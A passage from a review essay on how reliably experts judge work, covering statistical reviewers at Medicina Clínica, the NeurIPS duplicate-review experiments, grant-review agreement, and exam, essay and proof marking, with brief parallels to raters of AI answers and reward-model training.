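The evidence for statistical reviewers comes from one journal, *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical weekly. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested two aids on 129 manuscripts. Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers. The researchers randomly chose about half to go also to one of 39 statistical reviewers. Separately, they chose about half whose clinical reviewers would receive a letter with a reporting checklist and references to several other checklists. This produced four groups: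 neither aid, statistician only, checklist only, and both.

Two evaluators, who did not know which group a paper belonged to, scored 115 of the papers before and after review. They rated 36 items from 1 to 5, for a total between 36 and 180, and the average paper started at 84.5. The two groups without a statistician improved by 4.5 and 4.7 points, and the two with one improved by 9.1 and 11.3. Cobo and colleagues put the effect of the statistician at 5.5 points, equivalent to raising five or six items by one point each. The largest gains were in the description of statistical methods, clarity of reporting and study design. The checklist added only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

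The published confidence intervals look too narrow. The interval given for the statistician's effect is 4.3 to 6.7, but with 115 papers and a standard deviation of 6.4 points in their improvement, the 95% interval should be about 3.2 to 7.8. The statistician's effect is still clear with the wider interval, but the checklist's interval becomes about −1.4 to 3.2, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from the checklist.

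It is also unclear why the statistician helped. Papers in those groups had three reviewers instead of two, and a third clinician might also have helped. The trial was a weak test of the checklist, because the letter only suggested using it and the researchers never asked whether anyone had.

Cobo, Cortés and colleagues later tested a stronger version at the same journal, in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (*BMJ*, 2011). Cobo, a senior statistician, compared each paper in one group with the relevant reporting guideline and wrote to its authors about whatever was missing. Of the papers with this extra review, 43% improved in overall quality, compared with 20% of the others. The main comparison was less certain, showing a gain of 0.25 on a five-point scale with a margin of error that just included no effect. Each extra review contained about 13 suggestions and took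 about 70 minutes to prepare. Authors followed these suggestions less closely than those of the ordinary reviewers, perhaps because some came too late, such as a request to justify a sample size that had been chosen without a reason.

In the 2011 trial, the evaluators guessed a paper's group correctly 62% of the time, so they may have favoured papers with the extra review. Vilaró, Cortés and colleagues acknowledge this risk in *Adherence to reporting guidelines increases the number of citations* and use citations as a more neutral measure. Across the two trials, papers reviewed with both a statistician and a checklist gained 43% more citations, but the margin of error ran from 3% to 98%. Citations are also a poor measure of errors, since researchers can cite a flawed paper many times.

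A small trial at another journal supports the idea of a dedicated checker. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) covered 24 reports of randomised trials submitted to *BMJ Open*. For half of them, a researcher who knew the reporting guideline well checked eight items and sent the authors a precise request for each gap. After revision, these papers adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 in the other group. The averages include estimated scores for six papers that the journal rejected. The check was slow, taking 87 minutes per paper.

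### Beginners with nine questions

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest measurement of detection. It tested 119 early-career researchers, mostly doctors, who had never reviewed a clinical trial. They first completed a training module, in which they got an average of 60% of the exercises right. Each then received one manuscript and an online tool called COBPeer. In eight of the tool's nine sections, they checked whether the manuscript reported something essential, such as how the researchers had randomised patients or what harms the treatment caused. In the ninth, they compared the trial's main outcome with the one registered in advance.

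The researchers compared the beginners' answers with the reports of the journals' own reviewers, an average of 2.5 per manuscript. An item counted as flagged if any of the manuscript's reviewers had raised it. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews provided the reference standard, judging 421 of the 1,071 items (39%) inadequate.

| | Beginners with COBPeer | Usual reviewers combined |
|---|---|---|
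| Detection rate | 84% | 19% |
| False-alarm rate | 37% | 20% |
| Share of flags that were right | 59% | 38% |
| Items classified correctly, out of nine | 6.39 | 5.03 |

The scores out of nine understate the difference. Most items were adequate, so someone who flagged nothing would have scored 5.46, more than the usual reviewers. Those reviewers flagged adequate items about as often as inadequate ones, partly because of how the researchers counted flags. For example, they could count an objection that a trial was unblinded as a flag even when the paper clearly reported the lack of blinding. The objection might be a fair criticism of the trial, but it would still count as a false alarm about the reporting.

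The beginners had little experience to draw on, so the tool, the training and the single task probably account for most of their success. The study doesn't show that beginners are better reviewers than experts, because the journals' reviewers had many other things to judge and nobody had specifically asked them to check these nine items. The study also had no group of experienced reviewers with the tool, or of beginners without it.

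A narrow question can make up for a lack of experience because missing information is easy to overlook. A methods section can read well without explaining how staff were kept from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. To notice the gap, a reviewer must remember that the explanation should be there while also thinking about the statistics, the earlier literature and whether the paper matters. A beginner with COBPeer only has to look for the explanation and answer yes or no. The tool also requires an answer to every question, whereas an ordinary reviewer may notice a gap and not mention it, so some of the difference in detection may come from gaps that reviewers noticed but didn't report.

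The beginners' accuracy with COBPeer depended on the item. They detected 89% of the papers with inadequate information about trial registration and wrongly flagged only 5% of the adequate ones. For harms they detected 97%, but they also flagged 92% of the papers that reported harms adequately, so their answers were almost useless. Under COBPeer, an item counted as incomplete if a single detail was missing, while the experts objected only if the gap would seriously hinder a systematic review. A strict checklist can therefore have a high detection rate just because it leads reviewers to flag nearly every paper.

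The beginners also noticed 61% of the cases in which authors had changed their main outcome, compared with 11% for the usual reviewers, but their false-alarm rate was higher, at 23% compared with 2%. An undisclosed change can be serious because it lets authors present whichever result turned out best. Finding one requires checking the trial registry, which few reviewers seem to do unless asked.

### Why a reminder is not enough

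If narrow questions help, journals could simply email them to their existing reviewers. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested this in two randomised trials covering 421 published articles in total. Reviewers in the reminder groups received a list of ten important and often neglected items, with a short explanation of each, and a request to check them. Published reports of clinical trials then covered 69.3% of the items adequately, against 66.6% without the reminder. For published trial protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Speich and colleagues also cite a trial in which sending reviewers the registered main outcome did not make published outcomes match the registry more often.

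These results don't necessarily contradict the COBPeer study, which measured what the checkers reported. Speich and colleagues measured the published article, which improves only if the reviewer reads the email, checks the items and reports the gaps, and the authors then fill them. The trials can't show which step failed. Authors may have ignored good comments, as they sometimes did in the 2011 trial at *Medicina Clínica*. Reviewers were also free to ignore the email, whereas the beginners using COBPeer had to answer the questions to finish their task.

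This difference would explain much of the pattern across the trials. After a short course or a reminder, reviewers know of more things to check but have no more time or attention for the review. A dedicated checker has time set aside for the task, and the editor can see whether it has been done. Specialist knowledge probably matters more for judging a statistical analysis than for noticing that a paper never mentions harms, but the trials of statistical reviewers did not separate the two.

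These aids have succeeded mostly with missing information, which is easier to put on a list than a flaw in reasoning. Most reviewers of the fictitious migraine trial failed to notice that its results did not support its conclusions. A form could include a question about this, but answering it would still take judgment, and none of these trials tested whether the question would help.

Raters of AI answers could be given a line in their instructions, like the email, telling them to look up every reference, or a form, like COBPeer, that they cannot submit until they have recorded whether each reference exists and supports the claim. The trials suggest that the form would catch more invented references, although a rater in a hurry can tick a box without looking anything up.

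## Experiments that had the same work reviewed twice

The result of a planted-error experiment depends on which errors the experimenter chose. Researchers can avoid this problem by sending the same paper or grant application to two groups of reviewers and comparing the verdicts. Nobody has to know which verdict is right, but this design measures only agreement. At NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, each of two committees rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some researchers attribute such results to unreliable judgment, and others to reviewers with different expertise noticing different faults.

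### Two committees at NeurIPS

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who were in charge of selecting papers in 2014, ran the first experiment and later reanalysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions, split the reviewers at random into two committees, and had both review all 170. Four papers dropped out. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). Each paper went to two sets of reviewers, and neither set knew about the other.

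| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Conflicts expected from coin flips | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same share with coin flips | 75% | 77% |

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them. The real committees disagreed on about a third fewer. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021.

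The 2014 figures are imprecise because each committee accepted fewer than 50 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have repeated between 38% and 64% of the acceptances. The 2021 experiment was larger, but its headline figure slightly overstates the committees' consistency because it counts as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%. Some conflicts could also have arisen because, for 50 papers, authors replied only to the reviewers who had given higher scores. But the conference accepted only two of those papers, so this can't explain many of the 203 conflicts.

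The committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choices would have produced about one match.

*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) calls these two experiments the only direct measurements of how often a second committee would change a conference's decision. Huang used public review scores to estimate this rate for ICLR from 2017 to 2025, and got 20–25%. The same method gave 21.9% for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where the measured rate was 26.6%, so the ICLR estimates may be too low.

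### Grant applications

Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published an earlier experiment of this kind in *Science* in 1981. They had new reviewers score 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of the proposals, and the new scores would have reversed its decision in 25% of cases. Coin flips would have reversed 50%. The researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on its merits and half on the luck of which reviewers it got.

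Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that these were not real reversals. Cole, Cole and Simon had ranked the 50 proposals in each field by the average score from each set of reviewers, and counted a reversal whenever a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, whereas NSF officials also read the reviewers' comments and, in economics, consulted a panel. Harnad added that the reversals were just a dramatic way of presenting the correlation between the two sets of averages, which was 0.60 to 0.66. He was right about this, because if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.63 by itself puts about 28% of proposals in different halves of the two rankings.

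The NeurIPS committees conflicted on almost the same share of decisions as the NSF's 25%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.5 for the NSF and 0.34 for NeurIPS. The NSF's kappa is higher because random decisions would conflict more often at its acceptance rate of one half than at NeurIPS's rate of one quarter.

The best-known modern experiment had a much worse result. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality, either in their scores or in their written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

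However, the NIH had funded all of these applications, some at once and others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The experiment therefore tested whether reviewers could tell good applications from excellent ones. They might have agreed much more if some of the applications had been bad.

When the work under review varies little in quality, agreement can look poor even if reviewers give similar scores. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed almost 90,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers' scores for the same application were closest together at one funder, the Foundation Dam. Yet Dam had the lowest intraclass correlation for a single review (0.18, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 at the others), because its applications also scored close to one another. The funders would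 need 8 to 14 reviewers per application for the intraclass correlation of the average score to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

### The average across journals

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation between reviewers was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.40), and the mean kappa was 0.17 (0.13 to 0.21). Agreement was no better in the natural sciences than in the social sciences.

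Even these low averages may be too high. Larger studies found less agreement, which suggests that journals mainly published the small studies that found high agreement. When Bornmann and colleagues gave more weight to the large studies, the mean intraclass correlation fell to 0.23.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reaches a more favourable conclusion about a German journal, *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*. It replaces the usual kappa with an alternative version and finds that reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance but not rejection. The choice is legitimate, because statisticians disagree about how to correct for chance agreement. But a different correction changes only the agreement score, and an editor would still receive conflicting recommendations just as often.

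### Noise or different expertise?

Cortes and Lawrence divided the 2014 review scores into a part shared by all of a paper's reviewers, a part reflecting each reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and a remainder specific to one reviewer's view of one paper. After they removed general harshness, the shared part and the remainder accounted for almost equal shares of the variation. If the remainder is noise, about half of the remaining variation in a reviewer's scores carries no information about the paper.

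But the remainder could also contain knowledge that only one reviewer has. Bornmann and colleagues quote two researchers who defend low agreement for this reason. Bailar saw too much agreement as a sign that some reviewers were redundant, and Langfeldt argued that a panel whose members disagree may be highly competent because it represents many views of what makes research valuable.

A panel of reviewers with different expertise can judge papers better than any of its members. Suppose a journal receives 100 papers, of which 20 have a statistical flaw, 20 have a clinical flaw, and 60 are sound. A statistician rejects exactly the papers with statistical flaws, and a doctor rejects exactly those with clinical flaws. They disagree on 40 papers, and their kappa is −0.25, meaning they agree less often than chance would predict. Each catches only half of the flawed papers, but an editor who rejects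 every paper that either of them rejects will get all 100 decisions right. Two reviewers who each rejected 20 papers at random would be useless, yet they would agree more often, with a kappa of 0. The editor has to read the reviewers' reasons, though, because if the scores are averaged, a high score from the doctor could offset a low one from the statistician.

Aczel and colleagues are sceptical of this defence. They point out that journals rarely ask reviewers to apply different criteria, and that most studies of agreement had reviewers rate papers on the same scale. Disagreement can help science when researchers argue openly about published evidence, but Aczel and colleagues doubt that it is as constructive between reviewers before publication.

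The experiments with whole committees are also hard to reconcile with the defence. If a good committee combines several kinds of expertise, two such committees should reach similar decisions, even when their members disagree. The 2021 NeurIPS organisers randomly split each paper's reviewers between the two committees, so neither had a systematic advantage in expertise, yet half of the acceptances still changed. Missing expertise could explain this result only if committees of about four people very often lacked the one specialist who would have spotted a problem.

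The NIH researchers also held four mock panel meetings, which Carnes and Pier (2017) describe in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Before discussion, alpha among the individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels. Each panel seems to have settled on its own standard, since pooling real knowledge about the applications should have brought the panels closer to one another as well. The narrow range of quality limits this evidence too, but it can't explain why discussion increased agreement only within panels.

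Some evidence fits the defence. In Norway, specialists disagreed with one another about 15% more than general panel members did, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected the opposite. Specialists may see problems on which informed people differ, or they may get the most complicated applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that expertise made almost no difference to how often pairs of reviewers agreed about funding an application. They agreed on 81–82% of the weaker applications and 33–35% of the strongest, whether their expertise was high or low.

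Reviewers could also notice the same faults and judge them differently. According to Hamilton's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), one of the researchers behind the NIH experiment was surprised that reviewers who each scored consistently could still give different scores for the same number of weaknesses. In Norway, correcting for how harsh each reviewer is in general would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Stephen Cole argues in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations* that scientists in every field lack agreed standards for judging research at the frontier, and that low agreement is therefore not the fault of peer review.

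### Comparing the faults that reviewers name

Scores alone can't show whether reviewers disagree because their expertise differs or because their judgments are noisy. To find out, researchers would need to have at least two reviewers from each specialty read every paper, list the faults each reviewer named, and check which ones were real. If expertise explains the disagreement, two statisticians should name mostly the same statistical faults, while a statistician and a doctor should name different ones. If noise explains it, the faults named by two statisticians should overlap little more than those named by a statistician and a doctor, or many of the faults should turn out not to exist. Reviewers who name the same faults but give different scores are applying different standards.

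Bornmann and colleagues found very few studies that compared reviewers' comments. *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 journals, comes closer than most because reviewers answered separate questions about each of 107 manuscripts. They agreed at least partly on flow and structure in 72% of cases, but on the statistics in only 52% and on whether the data supported the conclusions in 53%. Differences in training could explain the disagreement about statistics, but they are a weaker explanation for the disagreement about conclusions, which any reviewer should be able to assess.

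In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The organisers had formed the committees at random, so the disagreement most likely arose because reviewers missed problems, raised unfounded ones, or were unsure what to flag.

The best evidence on real faults comes from the search of clinical trial reports for contradictions. Most of the contradictions found were each spotted by only one of the three scientists. All three had the same task, so different expertise is unlikely to explain this. A panel can outperform its individual members simply because they overlook different things by chance, as long as someone can confirm the faults they report.

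### Merit and mistakes

Agreement about a paper's merit also doesn't reliably show whether reviewers have noticed its mistakes. NeurIPS reviewers gave each paper one overall score that covered originality and importance as well as soundness. After the 2021 experiment, the organisers showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews and asked why the verdicts had differed. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. But in some cases, only one committee had noticed an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method.

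The organisers had planned to accept any paper that either committee accepted, unless the other found a fatal flaw. They rejected only four papers for such a flaw, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Serious errors that only one committee noticed therefore account for few of the 203 conflicts. The experiment can't show how many errors both committees missed, because a paper with a false theorem counted as an agreement if both accepted it.

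Cortes and Lawrence also point out that agreement between committees doesn't show that their decisions are good. If a conference accepted papers according to how many references they contained, its committees would agree perfectly but choose badly. To gauge whether the 2014 decisions were right, they counted citations seven years later. Review scores had almost no correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). Reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones, although citations are a crude measure of quality and the narrower range of scores among accepted papers could have lowered the correlation.

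A rater who chooses between two AI answers makes an overall judgment, much as a conference reviewer does, and may weigh accuracy against clarity and completeness. The repeat-review experiments suggest that such raters will often disagree when both answers are good, even if each rater is competent. The experiments are less relevant to raters whose job is to find mistakes.

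## How reliably experts mark exams, essays and proofs

In early studies of exam marking, teachers gave the same geometry paper anything from 28 to 92 out of 100. Exam boards have since introduced common marking schemes and begun checking examiners as they work. In England, a candidate for one qualification in mathematics has a 96% chance of getting the grade that senior examiners' marks would produce, but for one in English the chance is 52%. These percentages measure accuracy against senior examiners' marks, and experts' answer keys can also contain errors.

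### Edgeworth and the luck of the examiner

In 1888 and 1890 the economist Francis Edgeworth estimated how much success in a competitive examination depended on which of several equally competent examiners marked the work. In *Problems in Probabilities*, he describes collecting marks that two examiners had given to the same papers. To measure how far the two marks typically differed, he squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root. For 400 English compositions, the typical difference was 67 marks, or 30% of the average mark of 227. The examiners' averages differed by about 20 marks, but a constant gap like this does not affect the order of the candidates. Without it, the typical difference was 28%.

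| Work marked | Typical difference between two examiners (% of average mark) |
|---|---|
| High school geometry and history | 15% |
| Cambridge classics, mixed papers | 18% |
| India Civil Service, Latin prose | 20% |
| Oxford philosophy | 21% |
| Cambridge classics, composition only | 25% |
| English composition | 28% |

Examiners disagree with each other partly because they are inconsistent with themselves. A teacher called Mrs Bryant marked forty geometry papers twice, some weeks apart, and her second marks differed from her first by 12%.

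Candidates usually sat about ten papers, so many of these differences cancelled out. The typical difference in a total of ten equal papers is only √10 times that of a single paper, so a 15% difference per paper becomes less than 5% of the total. Even so, Edgeworth calculated that when 171 candidates competed for 50 clerkships, a different set of examiners would probably have chosen seven different winners. He counted only 17 of the 50 as safe, meaning that the odds against their losing their places were at least 100 to 1.

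He had no second set of marks for the clerks, so he borrowed the 15% from other examinations, choosing the lowest figure he had observed. He also assumed that an examiner's errors in one subject were unrelated to errors in the next. If one harsh examiner marked several of a candidate's papers, fewer of the errors would cancel.

Edgeworth defined a "true mark" as the average that an indefinite number of competent examiners would give. To test whether human estimates follow regular laws, he asked 96 people to guess his weight, and their average matched it exactly, at 10 stone 11 pounds. But when he asked 80 people how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a gold sovereign, half of them guessed about 50 or more, when the answer is six. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most people share. Edgeworth could check the guesses about the notes with a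 scale, but he had no similar way to check the examiners' average mark for an essay.

### One paper, many teachers

In 1912 and 1913 the American psychologists Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott had teachers in many high schools mark the same exam papers. Marks from 142 English teachers ranged from 64 to 98 for one paper and from 50 to 98 for another. More than 110 mathematics teachers gave one geometry paper marks between 28 and 92. According to Meadows and Billington, Starch and Elliott had expected marking to be more consistent in mathematics. They suggested that some teachers had deducted marks for untidiness while others ignored it, and that the teachers' schools had different standards.

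A range exaggerates disagreement because one eccentric teacher can set either end of it, and adding teachers can only widen it. The middle half of the marks for the second English paper lay between about 75 and 85, which is much narrower than the full range but still a large difference for a pupil near the pass mark.

Starch then tested his own explanation about schools. He had ten instructors in one university department mark ten English papers, and they differed from the average by 5.3 points, almost as much as teachers at different schools (5.4). Adjusting for each instructor's general harshness reduced this to 4.3. Instructors also disagreed with themselves when they re-marked their own papers without seeing the first marks. Starch concluded that general harshness accounted for only 1.0 of the 5.4 points, and that most of the rest came from instructors giving different credit for the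 same fact or error and from their own inconsistency. He got the 1.0 by subtracting one average from another, but independent sources of variation add as squares. Calculated that way, harshness accounts for about a third of the variation rather than a fifth.

The main objection to the early experiments is that the teachers had no common marking scheme. The College Entrance Examination Board, which set entrance exams for American colleges, gave its readers the same instructions and had them work together for several days under supervisors. Two readers independently marked 413 algebra papers and 396 geometry papers from June 1921. *On the Reliability of Examination Markings* (1922), a letter in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, reports that their marks correlated at 0.986 for algebra and 0.956 for geometry, and infers that two marks for the same paper would differ by only a few points.

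That is roughly right, but a correlation also depends on how much the candidates differ. If the geometry marks had a standard deviation of 20 points and two readers' marks had a correlation of 0.956, the differences between their marks would still have a standard deviation of about 6 points. A correlation is also unaffected by any constant gap between the readers. The Board's readers were still clearly far more consistent than the teachers in Starch and Elliott's experiment, so much of the teachers' disagreement about geometry was probably about how to award marks rather than what the pupil had got wrong.

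Training seems to have helped less with essays. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) repeated the English experiment with teachers from one school district who had trained in the same method of assessing writing. Their marks for one student's paper still ranged from 50 to 96.

Experienced examiners also change their minds. In a British test in the 1930s, 14 of them marked 15 school certificate scripts that had all received the same moderate mark. They gave the scripts more than 40 different marks, according to United Press Association's *Chance of Pass*. When they marked the scripts again 12 to 19 months later, they changed their verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of 210 cases (44%). Middling scripts are the most likely to cross a boundary, so the examiners would have changed fewer verdicts on an ordinary mix.

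### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

In the best-known study of essay marking, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) wanted to find out why people disagree about student writing, as a step towards closer agreement. They asked 53 readers, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, to sort 300 essays by new college students into nine grades. They deliberately gave no guidance, so each reader had to decide what counted as good writing.

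In a study by Diederich and colleagues, about a third of the essays received all nine possible grades, and every essay received at least five different ones. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31. The researchers attributed more than half of the variation in grades to random error or to readers' personal preferences. For example, some readers cared most about ideas, while others cared most about organisation or about grammar and spelling.

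These numbers are weak evidence about trained examiners with a marking scheme. Some of the raters were lawyers and executives, who do not normally grade essays, though even the English teachers' average correlation with one another was only about 0.41. The study is better evidence about raters given a vague instruction such as "choose the better answer", because they also have to decide how much each quality matters.

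Averaging can produce stable grades even from readers who agree this little. If two readers' grades correlate at r, the average of k readers has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When the correlation between two readers' marks is 0.31, the average of five readers' marks has a reliability of 0.69, and it takes about 20 readers to reach 0.90. High reliability means that another group of similar readers would put the essays in nearly the same order. If the readers cared little about factual accuracy, factual errors would have little effect on the average mark, however reliable it was.

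### Monitored scripts

Exam boards in England now check their examiners during marking. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose a set of candidates' answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The board's software mixes these answers, called seeds, into an examiner's work, typically as about 5% of the total. The examiner does not know which answers are seeds or what their agreed marks are. If an examiner's mark differs from the definitive mark by more than the permitted amount, the board may give guidance, retrain the examiner or stop them from marking. Some AI rating projects check raters in the same way, using items whose correct answers are known.

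Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, uses the resulting records to estimate how reliable grades are. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million of these comparisons from summer 2017, covering 453 GCSE, AS-level and A-level papers, which pupils mostly take between 16 and 18. Boards usually split the questions in a script among different examiners, so nobody re-marked whole scripts. Instead, Rhead and colleagues measured how far examiners' marks differed from the definitive mark on each question and added up the averages and variances of these differences. They then used a normal curve to estimate how often the total mark would fall on the wrong side of a grade boundary.

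The chance of getting the definitive grade ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. In *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, Sherwood reads about 74% for economics and 56% for history from Ofqual's chart. Earlier Ofqual figures for single papers were about 85% for physics and about 95% for French, according to Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers*. In every qualification, candidates had a more than 95% chance of a grade within one of the definitive grade.

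#### Why mathematics and essays differ

Mathematics exams consist mostly of short questions worth a few marks each, with objectively correct answers. Two examiners who apply the marking scheme carefully will nearly always agree, and their occasional slips partly cancel over many questions. For a long history essay, the scheme describes levels of quality, and the examiner must decide which one fits. One disagreement about an essay worth many marks can change the total as much as several slips in mathematics.

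How often candidates get the definitive grade also depends on the distance between grade boundaries. Suppose examiners' totals differ from the definitive total with a standard deviation of 4 marks, examiners are neither harsh nor lenient on average, and candidates are spread evenly within each grade. If each grade is 20 marks wide, 84% of candidates get the definitive grade. If each is 10 marks wide, only 68% do, although the examiners are just as accurate. A low percentage can therefore result from an exam that didn't spread the candidates out enough, as well as from disagreement among examiners.

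#### Are the other grades wrong?

Sherwood weights the subjects by their number of candidates and concludes that about one grade in four is wrong. By "wrong" he means that the grade would have been different if a senior examiner had marked the work, though he agrees that the word is emotive. An A-level examiner who commented on his article objected that two people can score a restaurant differently without either being wrong. Rhead and colleagues note that some answers have more than one legitimate mark, but that the boards record only one. Counting the others as correct would raise the percentages.

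Sherwood replies that a candidate receives only one grade, which may depend on who marked the script. This is a strong argument about fairness, but it doesn't show that a quarter of grades result from examiners overlooking something. Another commenter, an examiner since 1997, said that boards often choose seeds that cause disagreement, to see whether examiners have drifted from the standard. If so, Ofqual's estimates are too pessimistic about ordinary scripts. But they could also be too optimistic, because examiners may remember the agreed mark of a seed they have seen before, and Rhead and colleagues assumed that computers mark multiple-choice questions perfectly.

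Monitoring works best when the definitive mark is right. Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that this mark may be wrong when most examiners independently give a different one. Monitoring would then correct examiners who were right, making their marking worse even as their agreement with the definitive mark improved.

### Choosing the better of two scripts

In comparative judgement, judges read scripts in pairs and choose the better one instead of giving marks. Many judges do this for many pairs, and a statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model, then finds the scores for the scripts that best fit their choices. AI developers use the same formula to train reward models on raters' comparisons, so comparative judgement is the closest precedent in education for that kind of feedback.

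Asking judges to pick the better of two scripts, instead of marking each one, removes the effect of general harshness, because a judge who is harsh about everything still has to pick one. Such harshness caused perhaps a third of the variation among Starch's instructors. Judges can still disagree because they value different things in a script.

Researchers usually report a figure called scale separation reliability:

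reliability = (variance of the scripts' estimated values − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated values

If the estimates have a standard deviation of 2 and each has a standard error of 0.6, reliability is (4 − 0.36) / 4 = 0.91. In 2019, San Verhavert and colleagues combined 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per script, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two scripts, so 100 scripts need 500 to 700 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90.

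#### Adaptive pairing

Comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one provides little information, because the result is predictable. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information from a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first essay wins. This is 0.25 for two equal essays but only about 0.10 for essays two points apart on the model's scale. Alastair Pollitt therefore developed adaptive comparative judgement, in which software uses the results so far to pair essays of similar estimated quality. He reported reliabilities above 0.9, higher than ordinary essay marking usually achieves.

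Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, showed in 2015 that adaptive pairing can inflate this figure. In his simulations, reliability could look high even when the judges chose at random.

To see why, suppose all the essays are equally good and the judges toss coins. Under adaptive pairing, an essay that wins its first comparison by luck next meets another winner. If it wins five times in a row and then loses, it has beaten five essays that each had as good a record as its own at that point. With random pairing, some essays would also win five out of six, but the model would rate them lower because their opponents were average. Adaptive pairing also makes a lucky essay unlikely to meet the essays at the bottom, which would beat it half the time. The estimates therefore spread too far apart, and the formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality.

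Bramley's criticism applies only to the reliability figure for adaptive designs. Researchers can avoid the problem by pairing scripts at random, or test for it by having two separate groups of judges compare the same scripts. If the judges are choosing at random, the two groups' results will not correlate, however high the reliability within each group. AI developers who use earlier comparisons to choose pairs could run the same test on their raters.

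Comparative judgement also differs from RLHF in that it estimates a separate value for each script, so it needs many comparisons of every one. A reward model predicts an answer's value from its text, so it can learn from answers that raters compared only once. But predicting from text also lets it pick up any feature that raters tend to favour, such as length or confidence.

### Is this proof valid?

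Mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is valid, even though the standard seems unusually clear, because each step either follows or doesn't. In 2013 Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. About a quarter said it was and the rest said it wasn't, so two of them chosen at random would disagree more than a third of the time.

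The argument concerned the integral of 1/x, which is ln x plus a constant. The usual rule gives the integral of x^k as x^(k+1)/(k + 1) plus a constant, but it fails when k = −1 because it requires dividing by zero. In the argument, the constant was chosen to make the result (x^(k+1) − 1)/(k + 1), which does approach ln x as k approaches −1. But this gives the integral of 1/x only if the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. That is true here but not in general, and the argument included no justification for it.

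The theorem is correct, but the mathematicians disagreed about whether the proof's missing justification mattered. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. When Inglis and colleagues showed those who had accepted it an objection raised by others, most kept their verdict. More would probably have changed their minds if they had just overlooked the gap, although reluctance to admit a mistake could also explain why they didn't. Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

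One argument can't show how often mathematicians disagree about proofs in general. The researchers chose an argument with a debatable gap, and a proof of a false theorem would probably have divided the mathematicians much less. For borderline cases, a developer who asks raters whether a proof is valid should say how much justification it needs. Otherwise, a pure mathematician and an applied mathematician may notice the same gap but give the proof opposite labels.

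### When the answer key is wrong

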